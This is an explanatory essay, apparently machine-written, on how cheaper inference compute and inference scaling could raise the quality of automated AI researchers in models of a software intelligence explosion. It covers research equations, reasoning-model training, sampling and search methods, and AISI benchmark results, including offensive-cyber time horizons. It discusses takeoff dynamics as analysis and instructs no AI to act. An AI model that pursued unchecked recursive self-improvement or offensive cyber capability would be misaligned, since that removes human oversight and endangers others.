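# Inference compute and the quality of automated AI researchers in takeoff models

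## Training efficiency, runtime efficiency and the automated researcher

Takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast artificial intelligence would improve if AI systems did the research that improves it. Automated researchers are AI systems that do AI research a human would otherwise do, and early versions already exist. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad outline. Takeoff models mostly concern a later stage, when AI systems do all of this work and every improvement in AI strengthens the workforce looking for the next one. If progress then accelerates on a fixed stock of hardware, the result is a software intelligence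 explosion.

Takeoff models have usually attributed increases in the quality of automated researchers to training efficiency, and increases in their number to runtime efficiency. This division may no longer hold if using more compute to run a trained model can also make it a better researcher.

### Two uses of compute

"Compute" means computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. A developer first uses it to train a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers over a vast body of data until the model performs well. This training compute is used once for each model. Inference compute, also called runtime or test-time compute, is the computation used to run the finished model on tasks, and the total grows with every new task.

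If training a model takes 10^26 operations and one answer from the finished model takes 10^15 (both invented round figures), training uses as much compute as a hundred billion answers. A data centre that spent 100 days on the training run could then produce a billion answers a day.

This lopsidedness is why forecasters expect there to be many automated researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the number of copies that a developer could run on the hardware used for one frontier training run at "probably hundreds of thousands", each producing about ten words a second. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's inference compute, which is enough to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On research tasks of up to eight hours, models wrote about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second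 gives about 20 million researchers, though this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation makes the large assumption that a model good enough to do expert research costs about as much to run as present models do.

Training efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. If it doubles, the developer in the example can build the same model with half of the 10^26 operations, or use the full amount to build a model that would previously have taken twice as much. Runtime efficiency measures how little inference compute it takes to do a given task to a given standard. If it doubles, the data centre can produce two billion answers a day instead of one billion. Cheaper chips lower the price of both training and running a model without changing either efficiency, because both are properties of software.

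Training efficiency and runtime efficiency often improve together. In OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, which Forethought cites, the compute needed to run a system of fixed quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Runtime efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16 months. Some overlap is expected, because an algorithm that gets the same ability out of a smaller network reduces the compute needed both to train the network and to run it.

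### The research equation

Most takeoff models borrow their central equation from the economics of innovation. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in the productivity of whole economies, and, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount, economists have since applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as

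dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research effort, which combines the number and quality of researchers.

The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ = 1 and less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because people duplicate one another's work and lose time to coordination. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent β represents the "fishing-out effect", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once researchers have taken the easy ones. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) E^λ, which falls as A rises if effort is constant and β is positive.

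The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, compares these effects. Over the long run, software quality doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input.

In a toy model from Forethought, all research consists of writing papers, and one AI writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so one AI completes it in two months, and the same hardware can then run two AIs. Ideas have become harder to find, so the next doubling takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, which four AIs write in just over a month. Each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the previous one but takes three quarters as long.

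In the equation, λ is 1 here and β is about 0.58, since 2^0.58 is roughly 1.5. That makes r about 1.7. Suppose instead that the AIs duplicate some of each other's work, so that doubling their number multiplies their joint output by only 1.5. Then λ also drops to 0.58 and r falls to exactly 1. Two AIs write 1.5 papers a month and need three, so the second doubling takes two months, as the first did with a single AI, and so does every later one. If the AIs duplicate more work than this, or ideas run out faster, r drops below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

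The threshold at 1 follows from the further assumption that research effort under full automation is proportional to software quality, or E = kA, with k constant. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4, according to a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so what is included in E could determine whether growth accelerates.

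### How the models divide the work

Writing E = kA is easy. Justifying it requires a decision about what A measures, and Chan and colleagues consider two candidates.

If A is runtime efficiency, AI labour is almost automatically proportional to A, because fixed hardware can run twice as many automated researchers when each needs half the compute. Ord builds this proportionality into the model by setting AI labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency, and observes that such a model describes a "labour explosion" in which the researchers need not become any smarter.

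Suppose instead that A is training efficiency. The same training run now produces a more capable system, but the number of copies need not change. To keep E = kA, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains in capability, an assumption they flag as potentially questionable. They also say it is currently unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability.

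Training efficiency yields more capable researchers, and runtime efficiency yields more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same division outside the formal models. It multiplies tenfold annual growth in effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 2.5-fold annual growth in inference compute to get 25-fold annual growth in AI cognitive labour. The first factor represents the workers' quality and the second their number.

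This was a sensible way to treat the language models of the early 2020s. Such a model usually went straight to its answer. Each token cost a roughly fixed number of operations, which depended mainly on the size of the network, so an answer of a given length had a roughly fixed cost too. How good it was depended on what training had put into the network. A company that halved the cost of a token could run twice as many copies and had little else to do with the saving. (There were exceptions. Prompting a model to "think step by step" made its answers longer and often better.)

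Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The chain of steps can be short or long, so an operator can choose how much compute to spend on each answer. If runtime efficiency improves tenfold, a data centre that produced a billion answers a day can produce either ten billion of the same standard or a billion with ten times as much working behind each.

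Forethought noted in 2025 that the first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then amount to only a few thousand experts. Forethought treats this as a temporary reduction in the effective number of researchers, which will shrink as efficiency improves. But if longer thinking can raise a system to expert level, then reducing the compute needed for thinking can help a company improve the AI researchers it already runs, as well as add more.

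### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for changing the bookkeeping runs as follows.

1. Inference is getting cheaper: a given standard of performance costs less to obtain each year.
2. Spending more inference compute on a problem raises performance on it. The name for this is inference scaling.
3. The gain extends to AI research, including research judgement: skill at choosing problems, predicting which ideas will work and interpreting ambiguous results.
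4. Good results can be told from bad at an affordable cost. The verifier that does the telling may be a test suite, a proof checker, an experiment, another model or a person.
5. Better researchers speed progress by more than the extra researchers that the same compute could have run.

Runtime efficiency therefore affects both the number of automated researchers and their quality, meaning how much each one contributes in a given time.

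A sceptic might first question Premise 3. Mathematics problems and coding exercises have checkable answers, and solving them is very different from deciding which research programme to pursue for the next six months. Premise 4 matters because extra compute often produces more candidate ideas, which are worth little to a laboratory that lacks the resources to find the good one.

The comparison depends on premise 5, because compute used for longer thinking cannot also run another copy. If another copy always gave a better return than longer thinking, a well-run company would run more copies, and counting copies, as the usual models do, would be right even if the other four premises were true.

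There is some reason to doubt that running more copies is always better than having each copy think for longer. Tadepalli notes that a model that treats research effort as a single quantity implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, but the example shows only that quality is valuable, not that longer thinking can produce quality of that kind. A student given ten times as long to think may still not match Radford's research.

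### How fast inference is getting cheaper

There is strong evidence for the direction of the trend in premise 1, but its speed is much less settled. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

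The rate of decline varied considerably around the average. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles. The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell fastest when that level was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it.

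*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower price decline, of five- to tenfold a year, and attributes it to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. Only the algorithmic gains count towards runtime efficiency, and only they can drive a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate that removes hardware gains and uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. That estimate, based on a small set of models over a short period, is 1.17 log points a year, or about 3.2-fold. It is a better guide for a takeoff model than the 13-fold figure. Even at this slower rate, fixed hardware could do ten times as much work of a given standard after about two years.

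*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and finds that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task, however, stopped falling, because reasoning models raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. This doesn't contradict premise 1, which concerns the cost of a fixed standard of performance, but it does suggest that savings on each token have been going into longer reasoning. Whether longer reasoning improved the work depends on inference scaling and on how the extra tokens were used.

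## Ways to spend more compute on one problem

The simplest way to spend more compute on a problem is to let a model write for longer before it answers. An operator can also collect many answers and choose among them, or have many copies of a model work on the problem together. Some of these methods take more time and others take more hardware at once, so cheaper inference does not help them all equally.

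Much of the groundwork dates from a few months in 2024. In July, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured the effect of letting a model make up to 10,000 attempts at the same problem. A month later, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) compared ways of dividing a fixed compute budget. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 that September, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its reasoning model, R1.

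### Longer chains of thought

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which lets it record intermediate results and build on them. Each additional token also adds another pass of computation through the network.

Extra length helps only if the model can use it. o1 and R1 acquired this ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1:

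1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 solutions.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs the model's code against test cases, and rewards correct results. (A second reward covers layout.)
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
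4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that the text of high-scoring solutions becomes more likely and that of low-scoring solutions less likely, within limits on how far one adjustment can go.

Although DeepSeek did not reward length, the model's solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens during training as it increasingly checked earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result for o1, which solved 74% of that year's AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

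The third step also limits what the procedure can teach. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all receive the same reward, so the algorithm doesn't favour any of them. The model therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time.

Training may also limit how long a chain is worth running. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that models like o1 and the original R1 stopped benefiting from extra tokens once a chain was about as long as the longest they had produced in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that length. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders have trouble measuring it because they don't know how much compute the developer used on each training task. Where the older limit still applies, running a single chain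 past that length won't improve its answer, however cheap tokens become, until the developer trains the model on longer chains.

### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling increases the number of attempts without changing their length. The operator gives a model the same problem many times and uses a verifier to look for an attempt that works. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

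Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1−p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1−p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1−p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

1 − (1−p)^k

Take a problem that a model solves 1% of the time. One attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63.4% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance. (A hundred attempts do produce one success on average, but some batches contain two or three and about 37% contain none.)

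Scores on a whole benchmark rise more slowly than this because a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, for example, the share still unsolved after k attempts at each is 1/(k+1). One attempt leaves half of them unsolved, and nine attempts leave 10%. On a single problem with p = 50%, nine attempts would leave only a 0.2% chance of failure. The easy problems are solved quickly, and further attempts go mostly to problems where p is close to zero.

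The gains can still be large. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open-weight model, on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The model's tokens were cheap enough that five attempts at each fault fixed more than single attempts by GPT-4o and cost less in total. The five attempts fixed 29.6% for $10.80, while GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

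The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model lacks an idea the problem requires. If it does, every attempt fails. If it doesn't, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but 100 attempts now have a 43% chance instead of 63%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Each failure makes it more likely that the model lacks the idea and that the next attempt will fail too.

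Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small models trained on relatively little code, on a set of competitive programming problems. No Pythia model solved any of them, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Other models' attempts in the experiment varied only through random token choice, and the team suggests that varying them at a higher level, for example by attaching different descriptive tags to the prompt, might widen the range of solutions.

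The formula also doesn't show which attempts are right. Five hundred attempts at p = 1% yield about five right answers, and the 99.3% chance of at least one is the same whether or not anyone can recognize it. Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, from precision, the ability to pick that attempt out. On SWE-bench Lite, they used test suites to pick out right attempts. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised one model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from common selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

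### Choosing by vote or by score

Majority voting needs the least compute of those selection methods. The operator picks the most common final answer. Voting suits questions whose answer is a number or a choice from a list, since two proofs or programs rarely match. Voting among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and voting among 16 raised R1-Zero's from 77.9% to 86.7%.

In majority voting, the right answer only needs more votes than any other answer, so it can win with 30% if the wrong answers are scattered. But if 40% of attempts make the same mistake, adding attempts only makes that mistake more certain to win. A correct answer that appears in 1% of attempts has almost no chance of winning, although a proof checker would find it easily.

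Best-of-N selection uses a scoring model to choose among N answers. The scoring model is trained separately to predict whether a solution is correct, so it can in principle select a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. A common variant combines scoring with voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Three solutions that end in 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, would then beat a single solution that ends in 15 with a score of 0.9. o1 reached 93% on AIME when a scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem.

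OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 using the public test cases, additional model-written tests, and a scoring model. It earned 213 points, while choosing at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model earned 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection strategy, because the competition's own grading served as the verifier.

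### Search and revision

Best-of-N uses as much compute on a solution that went wrong in its first line as on a good one. Tree search avoids some of this waste by scoring partial solutions and abandoning the weak ones.

Snell and colleagues tested several search methods on competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2. In beam search with a budget of 16, the model writes 16 possible first steps. A scoring model keeps the best four, and the main model writes four continuations of each, for 16 candidates again. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. In lookahead search, the model also writes a few steps beyond each candidate before the scoring model judges it, which uses more compute per decision.

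The team trained a scoring model to judge individual steps. To get its training data, they had PaLM 2 finish the solution many times from each step and estimated how often it reached the correct answer. Beam search beat best-of-N on small compute budgets but often did worse on large ones, probably because a more thorough search also finds more text that the scoring model overrates.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of complete candidate solutions, such as different versions of an algorithm, each with a score from the verifier. A model rewrites some of the best, the verifier scores the new versions, and the strongest join the pool for the next round. The method suits problems with a numerical measure of success, such as how fast a program runs, because small improvements can accumulate over many rounds.

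A model can also revise one answer repeatedly. Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one, to teach it to correct its earlier attempts. Later revisions were better on average, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The team therefore selected the best answer from the whole sequence instead of accepting the last.

Easy problems did best when the whole budget went to revisions, since the first attempt was usually close. Harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, which could try a different approach. By matching the mixture to each problem's difficulty, the team could beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, using 64 attempts instead of 256. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at each problem. An operator would need to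 estimate difficulty with much less compute to benefit. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the right strategy also varies with the model and the scoring model.

None of these methods made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems, but more training compute did help there. On problems the small model could sometimes solve, extra inference compute could make it outperform a model about 14 times larger.

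### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that uses software tools in a loop. It runs a program or searches for a document, reads the result and chooses its next action. In a team, one agent may divide up a problem, assign the parts to others and combine their results. Agents may also write to one another directly. Unlike separate samples, agents in a team can change course in response to what another agent finds.

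The best-known example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* reports that the agents explored different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to consolidate promising ideas. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

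Each of the 10,000 agents wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, and sent roughly three messages an hour. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed a century to write as much as all of them did. These totals don't show how much of the benefit came from sharing ideas and how much from making 10,000 attempts. Research also can't always be divided among agents so well.

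How a team divides its budget can matter as much as the budget's size. *Allocation, Not Volume*, by Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, compared three arrangements on 228 yes-or-no questions about future events, whose answers can't be verified when the forecast is made. In the first, a critic reviewed a forecaster's work. In the second, several forecasters worked separately and the system combined their answers. In the third, a coordinating agent decided how to use the budget as it went along. With the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the coordinating agent gave the best available trade-offs between cost and accuracy.

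### Waiting time, hardware and the price of a token

Compute can be spent on one problem serially, in one long chain of tokens, or in parallel, in many separate short chains. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours. The same number of tokens split into a hundred chains of 10,000 takes 200 seconds if the chains run side by side. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a long attempt leaves room to explore and repair mistakes, while several short ones raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

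Serial work also uses hardware inefficiently. Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that training can process all the tokens of a text at once, but a model generating text must finish each token before starting the next. For each new token, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory and does little arithmetic with them. Many chains run together can share each fetch. Repeated sampling suits this because the attempts share a prompt and don't need quick replies, and Brown and colleagues expect it to cost less per token than ordinary chatbot traffic.

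The method that uses the fewest tokens may therefore not be the fastest. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that longer chains needed fewer tokens than voting to reach a given accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, but that voting could reach it 1.6 times faster.

For the same reason, a fall in the compute needed per token has different effects from a rise in the speed at which a model writes:

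| Method | Tokens cost a tenth as much | The model writes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| One longer chain | Ten times the length for the same money, but ten times the wait | The same chain in a tenth of the time |
| Repeated sampling, voting, best-of-N | Ten times as many attempts with no extra wait, if enough hardware is free | The same attempts sooner |
| Tree or evolutionary search | More candidates in each round | More rounds in the same time, if the verifier keeps up |
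| Team of agents | More agents | More exchanges of findings in the same time |

Some software advances bring both benefits. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, so the chip has less to fetch and can do more operations at once. Other advances, such as speculative decoding, mainly save time. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks the guesses together and keeps those that fit. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) also describe a version that has no draft model and guesses by matching repeated sequences in the prompt and earlier output.

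Takeoff models usually have a single term for runtime efficiency, which fits the number of automated researchers better than the depth of their thinking. When tokens get cheaper, a company can immediately run more researchers. If it spends the savings on longer chains of thought instead, results and the experiments that depend on them will come later, unless the model also generates tokens faster.

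### What current agent systems combine

Current systems combine several of these methods. An agent may reason at length before each action, test its work, revise what fails and hand parts of the job to other agents. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*, released in November 2026, lists multi-agent work, speed options and context compaction among the features available to developers.

Context compaction lets an agent do far more serial work on a task than fits in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. When the window fills, the model replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary, and the agent carries on from there. The summary may leave out something the agent will need later.

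Testers at the newsletter Latent.Space used more than 20 billion tokens on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They report in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could direct other agents, including ones that ran different models, and stay coherent over billions of tokens in one thread. They judged this from use, without a controlled comparison. They also describe the model as "lightly looped". A looped network runs some of its layers more than once, which adds computation before each token instead of adding tokens.

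*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, combines these methods in a simpler setup. Agents had budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main set of tasks. The software compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the smallest context window among the models. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. In one version of the experiment, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The software ended the attempt if a separate model found three or more consecutive submissions that meant the same thing, even if budget remained.

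## How much performance extra inference compute buys

An inference scaling curve plots a system's performance on a set of tasks against the inference compute it can use on each task. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 1 million to 10 million tokens is as wide as the step from 10 million to 100 million. The slope of the curve is the performance gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and the ceiling is the performance level at which more compute stops helping.

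Both depend on how one measures performance. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, sorted by how long each would take a skilled person. Eighty take an hour or less, and there are five tasks each of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Suppose an agent solves every task up to a certain length and none beyond it:

| Budget per task | Accuracy | Longest task solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 80% | 1 hour |
| 10 million tokens | 90% | 4 hours |
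| 100 million tokens | 100% | 16 hours |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy by a quarter and task length 16-fold, although both columns describe the same results. Accuracy rises less because most of the tasks were already easy. It also can't exceed 100%, so the accuracy curve would flatten after 100 million tokens even if a billion tokens let the agent finish a 64-hour task. Neither column measures how much more research the agent would get done, which is the input a takeoff model needs.

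### Gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues plotted inference scaling curves for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of the models on five benchmarks under identical conditions, and added existing AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

For the five main benchmarks, the team compared scores at evaluators' usual budget with scores at a larger one. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the slopes are roughly comparable.

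| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (jobs done through a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
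| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its budget rose by just over a third. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the improvement comes at smaller budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on 12 problems and has a reported spread of ±11 points.

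On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools, and a separate model marked their answers against physician-written criteria. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either, yet their scores rose a good deal. Much of the gain came from resubmitting answers, which added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they weren't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the team found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success. A researcher working on an open question has nobody to tell them whether each answer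 is right, so the 9.3-point gain is the better guide to what extra attempts would be worth there.

Even the smaller number reflects lenient scoring, because the team counted a model as successful if any of its submissions was right, including ones it later replaced. The curves therefore measure coverage and cannot fall. When the team counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had one.

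Many runs also ended with most of the token budget unused. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. The exception was TerminalBench, where about a third of attempts used every token. So some of the flattening occurred because models stopped producing new answers. A larger budget alone would not fix that, but organizing the work differently might.

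Splitting the largest budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the corresponding figure on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. It added only three to six points on the other three benchmarks, because each attempt there needs millions of tokens to make progress. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

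Context compaction probably matters a lot for long attempts, but the team used it in every run, so the results don't isolate its effect.

### Time horizons at larger budgets

Extra inference compute also lets models complete longer tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated these horizons for self-contained cybersecurity tasks at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

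Twenty times the tokens therefore bought six or seven times the horizon. If the horizon grows as a fixed power of the budget,

horizon ∝ tokens^a

then a is log 6/log 20 ≈ 0.60 for the first model and log 7/log 20 ≈ 0.65 for the frontier. Ten times the horizon would take 10^(1/a) times the tokens, or between 35 and 47 times as many. Results from Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reports in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, imply a somewhat better return. GPT-5.3 Codex went from a horizon of 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million, at a 50% success rate. At that rate, ten times the horizon takes about 21 times the tokens.

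Ord has made a similar point about money. As *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes it, agents can do longer and longer tasks, but the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing even faster than their length.

Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates the cost of attempting a larger task from a rise in cost relative to a human doing the same task. A person paid by the hour costs seven times as much for a task seven times as long. If an agent uses 20 times the tokens on that longer task, its cost relative to the person has only about tripled.

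Redwood Research expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, then faster as the task nears the limit of what the model can do. The research non-profit METR (2026) similarly sketches a graph in which agents' scores flatten sooner than humans' as spending rises. It considers this accurate for most tasks today, though that could change.

AISI's horizon estimates are less reliable for long tasks than for short ones. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May 2026, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the lengths of almost two-thirds of the tasks were expert guesses. The frontier estimate of 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite. Without a limit on tokens, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The exponent of 0.65 could therefore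 easily be too low or too high.

Larger token budgets also improved performance on "The Last Ones," a longer test that simulates an attack on a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the seven models, all released by February 2026, gained up to 59% when their budgets rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and showed no sign of a plateau. A later model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, leveled off within that range, at a high score.

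### The logarithmic axis

Ord's main objection to inference scaling concerns the logarithmic compute axis on which its gains are plotted. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, he looks at two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute. Both show accuracy on AIME climbing steadily as compute increases. Because the axis is logarithmic, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If ten more points take ten times as much compute, thirty more points take a thousand times as much.

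The early results of o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI gave the objection force. Supporters had told Ord that the model's high price would soon come down. Ord (2025) checked a few months later and found that the published estimate for the cheaper setting had gone up instead, from $20 a task to $200. He inferred that the more expensive setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. (This was a correction to an estimate, so it doesn't show that inference was getting dearer.)

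A benchmark score that leaves out cost can hide the exploding costs that Ord complains about. In a discussion of his series, he said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because developers were spending more on inference.

Falling costs weaken the objection considerably. At the 3.2-fold annual improvement in runtime efficiency that Tadepalli uses, a tenfold gain takes about two years. Over that time, a company with constant spending gets ten times as much effective inference compute, which adds ten points of accuracy in the example above. The same increase multiplies the time horizon by about four, given an exponent of 0.60 to 0.65. Because accuracy grows logarithmically with compute and the time horizon follows a power law, an exponential fall in cost produces steady gains in accuracy but exponential gains in task length. Whether cheaper inference can support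 an accelerating process therefore depends partly on which of these scales better tracks the value of research.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that logarithmic returns matter a great deal for everyday use but very little if a single $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. It leaves open which case is more realistic. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is an example of the expensive kind of query, since a 90% complete proof does not settle the problem. However, a takeoff would need many such results, and not all AI research problems have such a sharp threshold.

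### Whether newer models get more from each token

The slope that Ord takes as given may be getting steeper. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra compute than older ones did. Over the past year, the trend in frontier time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which means that time horizons doubled in about five-eighths of the time with the larger budget.

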